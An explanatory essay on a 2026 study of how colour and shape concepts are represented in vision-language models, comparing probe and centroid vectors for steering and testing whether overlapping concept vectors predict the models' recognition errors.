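Newer vision-language models process an image and a question together in a language model, rather than comparing one image vector with one caption vector. An image encoder produces a vector for each patch, and a projection turns these vectors into inputs for the language model. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies the projected vectors in versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma.

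They estimated a vector for each of the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, such as a red square. Their centroid method averages the relevant patch vectors from pictures of a single object, subtracts the overall average and scales the result to length 1. They also trained probes to detect each coloured shape among others. In a third method, they restricted the probes' vectors to ten dimensions, the number needed if colour and shape combine additively.

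To test a vector, they replaced one concept with another in every patch vector h:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v_A)v_A+(h\cdot v_A)v_B.$$

If v_A is red and v_B is blue, the model should now describe a red flower as blue. For coloured shapes, success required the model to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still recognize an unrelated object in the picture. The table gives success rates for Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, in that order.

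| Estimate | Colours in photographs | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4%, 61%, 4% | 0%, 2%, 0% |
| Probe restricted to ten dimensions | 32%, 92%, 16% | 44%, 47%, 18% |
| Centroid | 85%, 88%, 96% | 78%, 36%, 75% |

The unrestricted probes detected the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, but steering with their vectors mostly failed to change the models' answers. The earlier comparisons of probes and mean differences also showed that a probe can detect a concept accurately and still be unsuitable for steering. The angle between two such probes may therefore have little to do with how the model uses the concepts.

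Among the 36 centroid vectors, those for objects that share a colour or shape are more similar than those for objects that share neither, and in Gemma the cosines for these groups don't overlap. Savietto and colleagues add that similarity doesn't depend on which colour or shape the objects share. If that were exactly true, every colour average would have the same dot product with every shape average. The centred colour averages sum to zero, so this dot product would have to be zero, making colour and shape orthogonal. The six colour averages would also be equally far apart and form a regular simplex, as would the six shape averages.

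The pattern is only approximate, and further measurements suggest that colours don't form a simplex. Among 100 hues, neighbouring hues had similar vectors and the greens clustered together, so the colours form a distorted loop. The evidence that colour and shape are orthogonal is stronger, since the same colour vectors worked on photographs of many differently shaped objects. But two red objects or two squares would also be more alike than unrelated objects in their raw pixels, so the cosines alone don't show that training produced the pattern. Comparison with an untrained encoder would help test this.

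### Whether overlap predicts mistakes

Savietto and colleagues next tested whether models make more errors when object vectors overlap. They showed each model pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each picture, they found the largest cosine between the target's vector and that of any other object, then grouped the pictures by this value. Accuracy fell as the cosine rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

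These correlations use averages over groups of pictures, so they overstate how well the cosine predicts the answer for a single picture. The cosine is also high whenever another object shares the target's colour or shape, so a purple star and a blue heart could make a purple heart harder to find for reasons unrelated to the angle between the objects' vectors. A stricter test would compare pictures with the same number of shared features but different cosines.

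A second task avoids part of this problem because all the objects are squares. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one most similar to a target colour. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the score of the chosen answer and the average score of the others. They then calculated how much the chosen colour stood out from the others in its similarity to the target. This correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84 when they measured similarity by the cosine between concept vectors, and at 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance around the colour wheel. Both measures predicted the chosen answer about equally well, with accuracies of roughly 67% to 75%.

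The cosines therefore contain information about the models' uncertainty that hue alone does not. But equal steps around the colour wheel don't look equally large to people, so a measure based on human colour perception would be a stronger comparison than hue. These results link overlap between non-orthogonal concepts to errors, but they don't show that the overlap causes the errors. Changing the angle between two colour vectors while keeping the pictures fixed would test directly whether it does.
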